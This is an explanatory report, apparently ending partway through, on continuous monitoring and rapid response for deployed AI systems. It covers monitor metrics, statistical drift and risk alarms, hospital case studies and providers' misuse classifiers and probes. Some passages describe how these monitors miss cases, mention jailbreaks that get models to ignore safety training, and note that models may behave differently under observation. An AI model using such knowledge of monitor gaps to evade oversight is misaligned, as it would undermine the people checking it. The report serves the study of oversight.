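# Automated continuous monitoring and rapid response in AI risk management: how they work and what the evidence shows

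## What automated monitoring and rapid response are, and what is claimed for them

Automated continuous monitoring of AI means collecting and checking data on an AI system constantly, or at short intervals, once people are using it. A program, often itself an AI model, does the first round of checking. Rapid response means acting on a bad result by blocking an output, pausing the system or returning it to an earlier version (a rollback). Staff can do this, or software can do it automatically. The older alternative is periodic review, in which a team examines the system every week, quarter or year. A company might monitor its chatbot for users who want help with a crime, and a hospital might monitor a diagnostic model for a rising error rate.

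AI systems need watching after release because tests before release miss things. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), point out that such tests mostly take place in controlled settings and that the same model can respond differently to the same input. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals used to detect sepsis, missed 67% of the patients who had it even though it raised alerts on 18% of admissions, according to studies that Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) cite as a warning in *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems*.

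The idea is older than modern AI. Software teams were already building automated checks into their release process by 2008, and *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues, 2011) set out a monitoring programme for the computer security of US government agencies. *Continuous Monitoring of Information Security* (Radack, 2011), a NIST bulletin on the guide, explained that "continuous" meant only often enough to support decisions about risk. The word still causes confusion. At one of the workshops behind the 2026 NIST publication, a participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"

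### The loop

If a customer-service chatbot starts revealing one customer's address to another after an update on Monday morning, six things have to happen for the operator to deal with the problem properly.

The operator first has to record what users typed and what the chatbot answered. For an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools, with little supervision), the operator also has to record which files it opened and which commands it ran. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, also want operators to keep organisational records, such as who approved a change and which safeguards were in place. An investigator will need both kinds of record to work out why the addresses leaked.

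A monitor then scores the data. The monitor may be a fixed rule (no postal addresses in an answer), a statistical test, a second language model with instructions on what to look for, or an activation probe, which is a small classifier that reads the first model's internal numerical states. Large providers combine several of these. In the system Sidhu and colleagues describe, fast classifiers check inputs and outputs while the user waits, and only they can stop an answer before the user reads it. Slower, more compute-intensive classifiers re-examine whatever the fast ones flagged, and offline monitors periodically search pooled logs for failures that the real-time checks cannot detect.

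When a score crosses a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. Participants in NIST's workshops asked where the baseline for choosing that threshold should come from. In the next step, triage, staff or software separate false alarms from real ones, judge how urgent the real ones are and send them to whoever can act. The industry has no standard triage scheme, so an alarm rated "severe" at one company may be rated "moderate" at another.

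Once monitoring detects a problem, the organisation has to respond. For the leaking chatbot, rolling back to last week's version would probably be enough. NIST's 2011 guide rates planning how to act on monitoring data as at least as important as collecting it, and this planning seems to be underdeveloped in practice. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". *AI Governance Control Stack for Operational Stability*, a 2026 proposal for organising such controls, also argues that continuous measurement is not enough unless the organisation has tied it to approval rules and to a chain of people who must act.

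Finally, the operator revises the risk assessment to record that updates can break the separation between customers, and adds a test for this to the monitor. Most current tools help little with revising the assessment. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a statistical model for keeping risk estimates current, surveys recent monitors and argues that they detect whether risk has passed a threshold but don't estimate which dataset, model or piece of hardware the risk comes from.

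### Measuring a monitor

Four ratios describe how well a monitor works. Suppose the chatbot holds 2,000 conversations in a day and the monitor reads 1,000 of them. Its *coverage*, the share of activity that reaches it at all, is 50%. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 conversations are harmful and it flags 80 of those. Its *recall*, the share of truly harmful cases it flags among those it reads, is 80%. It also flags 45 of the 900 harmless conversations, so its *false-positive rate* is 5%. Staff receive 125 flags in all, of which 80 are right, and that share, 64%, is the *precision*. (Precision depends on the base rate, meaning how common harm is in everything monitored, and falls when harm is rarer.)

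A supplier can truthfully quote a recall of 80% for a monitor that misses most harmful conversations, because that figure covers only the conversations the monitor reads. For example, a monitor might read half of a day's conversations and flag 80 of the 100 harmful ones among them. If the unread half is similar, the day contained 200 harmful conversations and the monitor flagged 40% of them, which is its coverage (50%) multiplied by its recall (80%). The Epic Sepsis Model, also an alarm system, missed 67% of sepsis cases, a recall of 33%.

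Similar gaps occur in industry, where even a well-equipped operator can depend on people to detect many of its incidents. A 2025 study by Yan and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that humans reported 38.3% of incidents in a cloud provider's generative AI services, and automated monitors reported the rest. These were production incidents, so we can infer little from the figure about misuse or harm to the public.

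*Time to detect* runs from the start of a problem to the alarm, and *time to respond* runs from the alarm to the action that stops the problem. Their sum is the *exposure window*, during which harm can accumulate. According to *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, SecureWorld's summary of IBM's 2026 report on data breach costs, the organisations studied took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and 64 more to contain it, which gives an exposure window of 247 days.

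### The claims, and who makes them

Advocates of automated monitoring commonly claim that it covers more, works faster, keeps the risk assessment current, applies the same standard every time and costs less. All five claims appeared in the computer-security guidance of 2011. Dempsey and colleagues wrote that automation collects more data, more often and from more sources, and can find patterns that human analysts miss. They expected monitoring to update risk assessments as conditions changed, rather than only at formal authorisations, and to support a timely response. Radack added that automated scanning makes the work "more cost-effective, consistent, and efficient".

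These are standards writers' arguments about what such tools can do, and they came with reservations. The guide says that no organisation can automate its whole security programme, because people still have to maintain the tools and interpret the results. It describes checking every control at all times as impractical and recommends sampling. It also warns against building a programme around whatever data are easiest to collect.

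Researchers have applied these claims to AI. Sidhu and colleagues argue that automated detectors find signals that nobody could find by hand at scale, and that constant checking shortens the time harm goes unnoticed. They also expect the volume of alarms to become a burden. Kandikatla and Radeljić go further and write that monitoring detects drift (a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how inputs relate to correct answers), bias and security anomalies in real time, so that organisations "catch issues early". They propose a framework but offer no experiment to support that claim, and one of them works for a company, MaxisIT. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) bases its case partly on the European Union's AI Act, which requires a "continuous iterative process" of risk management for high-risk systems. The paper proposes that panels of AI judges score a system's real-world use.

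Vendors make stronger claims. *AI Governance Controls Embedded by IBM, Google, Credo AI* (Blake, 2026) describes a Credo AI product that maps a company's AI systems to several sets of rules, "replacing manual compliance tracking with continuous monitoring", whereas the 2011 guide described automation as supplementing the work of professionals. *AI Governance Enforcement Goes Real-Time With Vaikora* (Cross, 2026) reports that Vaikora, a product the vendor Data443 launched in October 2026, evaluates each action of an AI agent against policy and blocks violations before they execute. That would eliminate the exposure window for any violation it recognises, but however fast it is, how much harm it would prevent depends on the share of violations it recognises.

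The best-known figure comes from IBM, which sells security software. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the saving from extensive use of AI and automation in security at $1.93 million per breach, compared with organisations that use none. The average breach costs $4.99 million. The legal blog Alston Privacy reports that the extensive users also identified and contained breaches about 65 days faster. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), a commentary for executives, uses the saving to illustrate how AI helps security teams "move at machine speed". The 65-day reduction is useful, but it is only about a quarter of the 247-day average, so exposure still lasts months.

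It is also unclear whether automation caused the difference. Firms that automate heavily may have bigger security teams and better backups, either of which could lower the cost of a breach. The survey, which the Ponemon Institute conducted and IBM sponsored and analysed, covers 602 organisations that had suffered a breach. It therefore leaves out firms whose monitoring prevented one altogether, which could lead it to understate the savings. The survey is about using AI to monitor computer security in general, and was not designed to test whether monitoring AI systems saves money.

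### How much harm can speed prevent?

If harm builds up at a steady rate, the total is that rate multiplied by the exposure window. Take an invented system in which a fault causes 50 harmful events an hour. A team reviews the system once a week. A week has 168 hours, so a fault that begins at a random moment waits 84 hours on average for the next review, and the team then needs 24 hours to fix it:

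50 × (84 + 24) = 5,400 events.

Now add a monitor that raises an alarm within half an hour, and a procedure that stops the fault two hours later:

50 × (0.5 + 2) = 125 events.

That is a reduction of 98%, and it is the sort of figure that sells software. It assumes that the monitor catches every fault. Suppose it catches 80% and the rest wait for the weekly review as before. The expected number of events per fault is then

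0.8 × 125 + 0.2 × 5,400 = 100 + 1,080 = 1,180,

a reduction of 78%. Of those 1,180 events, 1,080 come from the faults that the monitor missed.

In general, the proportion saved equals the share of faults caught multiplied by one minus the ratio of the new exposure window to the old one, so it cannot exceed the share caught. In this example, instantaneous monitoring and response would save only 80%, while raising the share caught from 80% to 90% without any gain in speed would save 88%. If Yan and colleagues' figure applied here and monitors caught 61.7% of faults, the saving would be about 60%.

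If the alarm comes after half an hour but the repair still takes 24 hours, because nobody has the authority to pause the system at night, the saving drops from 78% to 62%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists the speed of human decisions among the limits on human oversight. The saving also depends on how often people already check the system. A team that reviewed it every day would take 12 hours on average to detect a fault and suffer 1,800 events, a saving of 67% without a monitor. Adding the monitor to the daily review cuts the number of events to 460. A vendor's percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often people looked before, and an organisation that drops its reviews once the monitor is running loses its protection against everything the monitor misses.

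The calculations favour monitoring in places by assuming that the review finds every fault the monitor missed, that the response stops the harm completely and that false alarms have no drawbacks. The steady rate of harm is also a simplification, since a leaked password can do all its damage in the first minute.

### The state of the field in 2026

To use that formula, an operator needs trustworthy values for recall and the two delays. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation studied how far the field has got with such measurements. In April and May 2025 it held three workshops for about 200 outside experts in all, one with 33 specialists from federal agencies, one with 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and one with 157 participants. Staff also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the material by subject. The resulting report, NIST AI 800-4 (Rao et al., March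 2026), divides monitoring into six categories, each with its own difficulties.

| Category | Question it answers | A difficulty that participants or papers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | No reliable set of correct answers to compare live outputs with |
| Operational | Does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines and services |
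| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Little research on how users and systems change each other's behaviour |
| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | Models that may behave differently under observation |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Many organisations do not check for breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Harm spread so thinly over thousands of people that no single case shows it |

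Their main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are "nascent". Participants knew of no trusted standards to monitor against and no vetted list of tools. Several mentioned cost, which casts some doubt on the claim that automation is cheap. Comprehensive monitoring takes computing power and qualified staff, and more of both when an agent works on long tasks. Others worried that human checking cannot keep up as a system gains users. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary, lists how to combine automated with human-validated monitoring, and how often to monitor, as open questions.

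NIST's staff used notes and chat logs to write a well-organised account of what practitioners find hard, but they did not test any monitors. Their literature review also stopped at June 2025, and researchers have since published monitors with mathematical guarantees on false alarms. But the reviewers searched for real-world case studies and advances in measurement, so their verdict on validated methods is still somewhat informative.

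Other surveys agree. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that monitoring can identify some undesired behaviour, but that there are important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world. It attributes this partly to companies releasing new models faster than anyone can evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions. Outsiders also see little of what the companies do find. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that six explicitly described monitoring of outputs, while five were vague about it. About half described a dedicated incident response process. Internal practice may well be better than the public documents suggest.

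### A ladder of evidence

The claim that a monitor works can mean quite different things, depending on the evidence for it. It helps to order the kinds of evidence from the easiest to obtain to the most informative about harm.

The lowest level of evidence is a laboratory test, in which researchers run a monitor on examples whose correct labels they already know and calculate its recall and false-positive rate. They can repeat the test at low cost and use it to compare monitors fairly. The results describe performance on those examples, which may be easier or cleaner than live traffic and do not include attacks by people who study the monitor and change their methods.

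A replay test runs the monitor on the records of a past incident to see whether, and when, it would have raised an alarm. The test uses real data and measures the time to detection. But the testers already know that something went wrong, often in detail, and may have used that knowledge to tune the monitor. The test also doesn't show whether anyone would have acted on the alarm.

An audit of live traffic checks the monitor's decisions on current use. Reviewing a sample of flagged cases gives an estimate of precision. Recall is harder to estimate because someone must also review a sample of the cases the monitor passed, and because correct labels in live settings are often late, expensive or missing, according to papers in NIST's review.

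A before-and-after comparison in the field measures what changed after an organisation switched the monitor on, such as detection time or the number of incidents. It covers the whole loop, including triage and response. However, other things such as the model, the users and the staff change in the same months, which makes it hard to tell what the monitor caused. Incident counts can also mislead, because a better monitor finds more incidents, so the recorded total may rise while the harm falls.

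The strongest evidence is outcome evidence, which shows that monitoring or response reduced actual harm (fewer patients hurt, less money stolen) relative to a credible estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Researchers could get it by introducing a monitor at randomly chosen sites first and comparing them with the sites still waiting. IBM's $1.93 million figure measures harm in money, while most studies of monitors don't try to measure harm. But it compares different firms at one time, with no before-and-after comparison and no random assignment of automation, so it falls short of outcome evidence even for computer security.

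## Statistical alarms for a rising error rate

A predictive model makes predictions that can later be checked, such as whether a patient has sepsis, a borrower will default or a card payment is fraudulent. Its operator can therefore count its mistakes, which is much harder for a chatbot. Statisticians have used this to build monitors with a provable limit on false alarms. But the correct answers, called labels, often arrive late or not at all, so some operators monitor the model's inputs, which they have immediately, while others wait for labels and test whether the error rate has risen.

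### Checking the inputs for drift

The cheapest check compares the cases reaching the model now with the cases its developers used. One common measure, familiar from credit scoring, is the population stability index (PSI). The operator divides an input, such as the applicant's age, into bands and computes

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the share of cases in band i during development and aᵢ is the share now. Identical shares give zero. By convention, a value below 0.1 counts as little change and a value above 0.25 as a large one.

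Suppose that 50% of a lender's applicants used to be over 40, 30% were between 25 and 40, and 20% were under 25. After an advertising campaign the shares are 25%, 30% and 45%. The index is

(0.25 − 0.50) × ln(0.50) + 0 + (0.45 − 0.20) × ln(2.25) = 0.173 + 0 + 0.203 = 0.376,

which is well into alarm territory. But whether the model now makes more mistakes depends on where it makes them. If it misjudges 5% of applicants in every band, its overall error rate is still 5%. If it misjudges 2% of the oldest group, 5% of the middle group and 12.5% of the youngest, its overall error rate was also 5% before the campaign and is now 7.6%. The index is 0.376 either way.

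The index can also miss a real problem completely. If a recession causes defaults among people who would have repaid last year, but the applicants look the same on paper, the index stays at zero while the error rate rises.

Hospitals have seen drift that appeared harmless. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on medical AI after development, describes a 2024 study by Kore and colleagues that found clinically meaningful drift in a model's data with no obvious drop in its overall performance. The drift may still have done damage, because an overall figure can hide a decline in one group of patients. Input checks are a poor substitute for measuring the error rate, but they are still worth running because they need no labels, can expose a broken data feed on the first day, and can show when the error rate needs a closer look.

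### Measuring the error rate itself

Risk monitoring tests directly whether mistakes have become more common. Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced the method in 2022, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) builds on it. "Risk" is the model's average loss, where each case has a loss between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, a mistake counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, so the risk is the error rate.

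Before deployment, the operator measures the model's error rate on labelled cases from normal conditions. This estimates the *source risk*, the benchmark for later comparisons. Because the sample is finite, the true source risk may be somewhat higher than the measured one, so the operator adds a margin to get an upper bound, U.

After deployment, the operator collects labels for new cases and averages the loss over all of them since monitoring began. That average estimates the *running risk*. Here the operator subtracts a margin, which shrinks as labels accumulate, and gets a lower bound, L. The alarm sounds when

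L > U + tolerance,

where the tolerance is the amount of deterioration the operator is willing to accept. By then, even a cautious reading of the new data looks worse than a generous reading of the old data plus the tolerance. If U fails with a probability of at most 5% and L with a probability of at most 20%, the probability of a false alarm is at most 25%, the limit Zhang and colleagues used in most of their experiments. An alarm doesn't identify the cause, which is a job for models that attribute risk to its sources.

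Take a model with a baseline error rate of 5% and a tolerance of 2 points, so that the alarm line is at 7%. Its true error rate jumps to 12%. To raise an alarm, the operator needs enough labels to shrink the margin below the gap of 5 points. For a sample whose size n the operator fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where δ is the permitted probability of error. With δ at 5%,

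n = ln(20) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 600.

At 100 labels a day, that takes six days. On the sixth day, the alarm still has only about a 50% chance of sounding, because the observed error rate may be slightly under 12%.

The six-day estimate is also optimistic because it treats the 5% baseline as exact. If that figure comes from 10,000 labelled cases, the same formula gives a U of 6.2%, the gap narrows to 3.8 points and the operator needs about 1,050 labels. A small baseline sample slows detection for as long as the monitor runs. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, cites evidence that the same kind of model can perform very differently from one hospital to the next, so a vendor's published accuracy is an unreliable basis for the source risk.

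A bigger problem is that the running risk is an average over the model's whole monitored history, so a long period of good performance dilutes a recent decline. Suppose the model had run for 100 days at 5% before the jump to 12%. The running risk would then take 40 days to reach 7%, even with no statistical margin. An operator can restart the average every month, or average only the most recent cases, but a shorter record is noisier.

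### Why daily checks cause false alarms

The 600-label calculation is valid for a single test at a sample size chosen in advance, but continuous monitoring repeats the test. Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With a fresh, independent test every day, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches 51% after two weeks, and the operator should expect about 18 false alarms over a year. A hospital with 50 such models would get two or three a day, which adds to alarm overload.

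Testing the accumulated data every day, instead of each day's data separately, delays false alarms but does not prevent them. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any fixed-sample test applied repeatedly to an endless stream of data eventually raises a false alarm, even if the model never changes.

An *anytime-valid* test limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often anyone checks the results. A crude way to build one is to divide the 5% among all future days, giving day k a share of 0.05 / (k(k + 1)). This makes each day's test stricter, so in the example the Hoeffding margin doesn't fall below 5 points until day 18, after 1,800 labels.

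"Testing by betting" is more efficient. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe the monitor as a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets, case after case, that the model's error rate is above the permitted level ε. Each new label multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ(z − ε),

where z is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, and λ is the size of the bet. The gambler has to choose λ before seeing the label. If the error rate really is at or below ε, the game is fair or unfavourable, and no betting strategy makes money on average. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 then says that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. An operator who sounds the alarm at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the monitor.

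In the running example, ε is 7%. If the true error rate is 12%, the best bet is a λ of about 0.77, which multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.71 after every mistake and by 0.946 after every correct answer. A typical day, with 12 mistakes in 100 labels, multiplies the wealth by about 5, so it passes 20 units towards the end of the second day, after roughly 190 labels.

The stricter test needs fewer labels than the original 600 because that figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the most variable losses possible. Mistakes that occur only 12% of the time vary much less. A one-look test that took advantage of this would need fewer than 100 labels. A test that allows daily looks needs two to three times as many labels as that one-look test.

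Real monitors do worse than 190, because nobody knows in advance that the new error rate will be 12%, and the gambler has to learn how much to bet. The gambler also loses money during good periods. With the fixed bet above, a day at the healthy error rate of 5% leaves the gambler with about 8% of the morning's wealth, and after ten such days it would take about 16 bad days to recover the losses. Timans and colleagues reduce this problem by tying the bet to the model's record so far and betting nothing while the average error is below the limit. Their theoretical bound on the delay still grows with the length of the good period before the change, and it shrinks as the excess error gets larger.

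### How the monitors perform in experiments

Farran compared a new anytime-valid monitor, PITMonitor, with all seven drift detectors in river, a Python library for streaming data. PITMonitor tracks calibration, or whether outcomes are distributed as the model's stated probabilities predict. It ranks each new result among the earlier ones and uses a betting-based test to detect when the ranks stop being evenly spread. Each of 10,000 runs on FriedmanDrift, a synthetic benchmark, had 2,500 stable cases followed by 2,500 after a change. The change was sudden, gradual, or local (confined at first to part of the input range and then spreading).

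| Detector | Runs with a false alarm | Delay, sudden change (cases) | Delay, gradual change | Delay, local change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 60 | 168 | 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 405 | 666 | 2,050 |
| HDDM_W | 90.5% | 15 | 46 | 586 |
| EDDM | 91.3% | 344 | 562 | 1,759 |
| KSWIN | 97% | 16 | 172 | 656 |
| PageHinkley | 99.6% | 1 | 6 | 70 |

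Four of the seven standard detectors raised a false alarm in more than 90% of runs. Their short detection delays mean little, because they cover only the few runs in which the detector had not already gone off. PITMonitor kept its false alarm rate within its 5% limit and detected the change in every run that had no false alarm.

ADWIN, an older method that compares recent data with earlier data, did better than PITMonitor in every column. It has no guarantee over an unlimited stream, and a stable period much longer than 2,500 cases would give it more chances to raise a false alarm, but on this evidence an operator could reasonably prefer it. Farran also ran the standard detectors with their default settings, and four of them needed the prediction errors converted into yes-or-no signals. Some of the poor results may come from that setup, but they are still relevant to anyone who uses a detector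 with its default settings.

Timans and colleagues used more realistic data. They set both the permitted error rate and the limit on false alarms at 10%, repeated each experiment 50 times, and monitored about a hundred possible decision thresholds for the model in parallel. In one experiment, the model had to recognise images of types not in its training data, and the researchers mixed a growing share of house-number photographs into a stream of ordinary pictures.

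A simple monitor raised an alarm whenever the average error over the last 50 cases passed 10%. It took 77 cases on average to react, but it broke the false-alarm limit in 71% of the settings. The betting monitor took 349 cases and raised no false alarms in any setting. Supplying ten labels per step instead of one cut the delay to 176 steps, but used 1,760 labels.

The other two experiments involved gradual change in real data. One used satellite images of buildings and land. Its model was trained on 11 years of images and tested on the next five, at one image per simulated day. With a one-year window, the betting monitor took an average of 239 days to detect that the error rate had passed the limit, though the delay varied widely between runs and settings. An older anytime-valid method took 329 days. In the other experiment, on roughly 12,000 recordings from a decaying naval gas turbine,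 a 50-case window cut the betting monitor's delay from 1,416 cases to 394.

The betting monitor raised no false alarms in any of these experiments, though its limit allowed them in up to 10% of runs. This suggests that it is more conservative than required, and therefore slower to raise an alarm. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, acknowledge that such monitors may be too slow where a late alarm is far worse than a false one. For these cases, they suggest a weaker guarantee that would limit how often false alarms occur on average. That seems the better choice for a model that screens for sepsis.

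The guarantees also depend on assumptions about the data. PITMonitor's proof requires that a healthy model's results be independent and follow one stable pattern, and Farran warns that a stream without such a pattern may raise the long-run false-alarm rate. A hospital that sees different patients at weekends may well produce such a stream. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) describes a related problem in models that forecast a series and adapt as they go. Their successive forecast errors can depend on each other, and adapting can amplify this dependence. The betting test of Timans and colleagues is less affected because it allows cases to depend on each other, provided that the expected error, given everything seen so far, stays within the limit.

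### When labels are scarce or late

All these monitors need labels, and a label may require a doctor's time or a laboratory test. Zhang and colleagues offer a partial answer, prediction-powered risk monitoring, in which a second model guesses the missing labels and a small number of true labels corrects its guesses. In its basic form the estimate is

error rate on unlabelled cases, by the guesses + (true error rate on labelled cases − error rate on the same cases, by the guesses).

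Suppose the guesses imply that the deployed model is wrong on 9% of 1,500 unlabelled cases. On 100 cases with true labels, the deployed model is wrong 12% of the time, but the guesses imply only 8%. The guesses understate the error rate by 4 points, so the corrected estimate is 13%. This correction makes the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor. If the second model is good, the estimate also varies less than one from the 100 labelled cases alone, so the margin shrinks faster and the alarm comes earlier. A poor second model can delay the alarm, because the combined estimate can take a wider range of values and the proof has to allow for that. The method reduces this risk by adjusting how much weight it gives to the guesses.

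Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In an image-recognition task with gradually increasing noise, the true risk passed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only the labelled cases raised one at about step 800. They also monitored a small language model answering questions from standard test sets, and made the questions harder from step 200. The risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. In that task the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target throughout.

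The guesses shortened the delay by about 20% in one task and 12% in the other. The gain is useful, but modest given that the monitor had 15 extra cases for every labelled one. Better guesses help more. On the question-answering task, the alarm came at step 509 on average with the weakest of five second models and at step 450 with GPT-4.1, the strongest.

Schirmer and colleagues monitor models that keep adapting to new data. They use no labels after deployment, and instead use the model's uncertainty as a stand-in for its errors. Their monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps on images with severe noise. It raised no alarm on unchanged images, or on satellite images where the error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance. It even detected a model that had collapsed and was giving the same answer to every input.

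The guarantee holds only if uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones about as well after the change as before it, and nobody can check this without labels. When Zhang and colleagues ran this monitor on their image task, it never raised an alarm in the period they studied. But their deployed model did not adapt, and Schirmer and colleagues had already reported that their own threshold method is better suited to models that do. Even so, I would not rely on this monitor alone where errors are dangerous.

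Late labels are a separate problem, because prediction-powered monitoring needs at least one true label from current conditions at every step. If a model predicts what will happen to patients over the next 30 days, every label is at least 30 days old, and the six-day delay in the earlier example becomes 36 days. At 1,000 decisions a day, an error rate 7 points above normal causes 70 extra mistakes a day, so the total before the alarm rises from 420 to 2,520.

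*Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes a model at one US academic medical centre that predicts whether cancer patients will need emergency care within 30 days. The model's developers separated "lagging" indicators, such as accuracy, from "leading" ones that staff can check before the 30 days are up. Like input checks, leading indicators can move without any change in accuracy, but they are better than a month without information.

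Labels can also mislead when the model works. Suppose a model warns that a patient will deteriorate, and staff treat the patient in time to prevent it. The warning then counts as a mistake in the records. El Arab and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues showing that this feedback can make a successful model appear to get worse, and that a monitor that accounts for it could prevent harmful retraining. None of the statistical guarantees above protects against this, because they all assume the labels are correct.

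### Evidence from hospitals

Many US hospitals don't monitor their models after implementation. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, cites a national sample in which 58.1% of hospitals did some post-implementation monitoring in 2024, and most of those had no continuous drift detection. The same review describes a COVID-19 diagnostic model over 19 weeks of use. Its AUROC averaged about 0.70 and ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 between periods. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, and guessing gives 0.5. It is hard to tell whether the variation between periods is drift or chance without knowing how many patients each period included.

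In one of the more careful examples, researchers in Amsterdam built a model to predict which blood cultures in the emergency department would come back positive. *Diagnostic stewardship for blood cultures in the emergency department* reports an AUROC of 0.81 in the test data and 0.76 in a live evaluation, though the drop may not be real because the uncertainty range for the live figure is 0.71 to 0.81. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, then monitored the model in real time with statistical process control, a technique from manufacturing that plots a measure over time and flags values outside its normal range. They also tracked admissions, the mix of patients and the rate of contaminated cultures. According to El Arab and colleagues, performance remained stable even though clinical conditions changed. The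 researchers did not show the model's predictions to clinicians, so the study provides no evidence on whether monitoring protected patients.

Monitoring at other hospitals has detected faults in routine care, and people have repaired some of them. El Arab and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Rohren and colleagues that traced variation in false positives to the scanner's manufacturer and to image artefacts, and a 2026 study by Cook and colleagues in which staff changed the rules for sending images to the software and replaced a model. Much of what these hospitals tracked, such as failed image transfers and user complaints, would not appear in an error rate. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, an account of monitoring a model that the Mayo Clinic introduced in 2018, likewise describes choosing an algorithm as only one part of a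 larger set of problems.

No one knows whether any of this improves patients' health. El Arab and colleagues screened 628 records and included 18 studies, only some of which covered AI in live use. They found no prospective intervention trials and no comparative proof that monitoring improves outcomes. Their search excluded hospitals' internal reports, vendors' documents and regulators' databases, so they may have missed useful experience, but a controlled trial would probably have appeared in the journals they searched. The live studies amount to audits of current use, and most come from radiology departments and wealthy countries.

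## Screening conversations for misuse

Providers of language models rarely learn what users do with the answers. Someone who asks how a poison works may be a nurse or may intend to poison someone. Providers therefore have to search for harmful uses in far more text than people could read, so they mostly use other models to do it.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review from August 2026, covers five current safeguards against people who want help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons: monitoring, filtering the training data, further training of the finished model, controlling access and testing before release. GovAI sets out limitations and research priorities for each. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also describes its classifiers as one layer alongside access controls, safety training and offline monitoring.

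### Checks while the user waits

In the simplest check, which needs no AI, Anthropic compares uploaded images with databases of hashes (short digital fingerprints) of known child sexual abuse material. This works only for images already catalogued. For other harms, Anthropic runs several classifiers at once during the conversation, each detecting one type of harm. When a classifier flags something, it can trigger "response steering", in which software gives the model extra instructions partway through the conversation, for example when a user seems to be generating spam.

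A classifier that is itself a language model needs computing power and time to read each conversation. One of Anthropic's designs read both sides of each exchange and cut successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) by more than half, but Anthropic reports that it increased compute by 50%. The company then split the work into two stages. A light classifier screens every exchange, and only those it flags go to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. A flag at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so more false alarms are acceptable at that stage.

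Suppose the light classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the heavy one costs 50, and the light one flags 4% of exchanges. The average cost is

1 + 0.04 × 50 = 3 units,

compared with 50 for running the heavy classifier on everything. The drawback is that the heavy classifier never sees what the light one misses. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 90% of those that reach it, the pair catches 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%.

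Activation probes cost even less. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h, that represents what it has read so far. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Developers learn the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples. If h has 5,000 numbers, the probe needs about 5,000 multiplications, whereas a large model performs billions for every token (a word or piece of a word). The model has to compute h anyway, so the probe doesn't need to process the text itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, recommends probes for this reason and describes text-based monitors as standard for leading models but potentially slow and expensive.

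*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combined probes with separate classifiers in a system that used one-fortieth as much computation as a classifier reading whole exchanges. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic, a small burden on ordinary users even if every refusal was a mistake. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and no attack made it answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. This is a good result, although an attack that worked on seven of the eight would not have counted as a success.

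Real-time checks also need the least stored data, because the provider can discard the text as soon as it has a score.

### Review after the conversation

Many flags are too uncertain to justify a block, so a slower model or a person has to review them later. A separate safety model can check the whole conversation against detailed rules, but it has to process both from the beginning. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), a Chinese news article on Anthropic's methods, some such systems use nearly a quarter of the available computing power.

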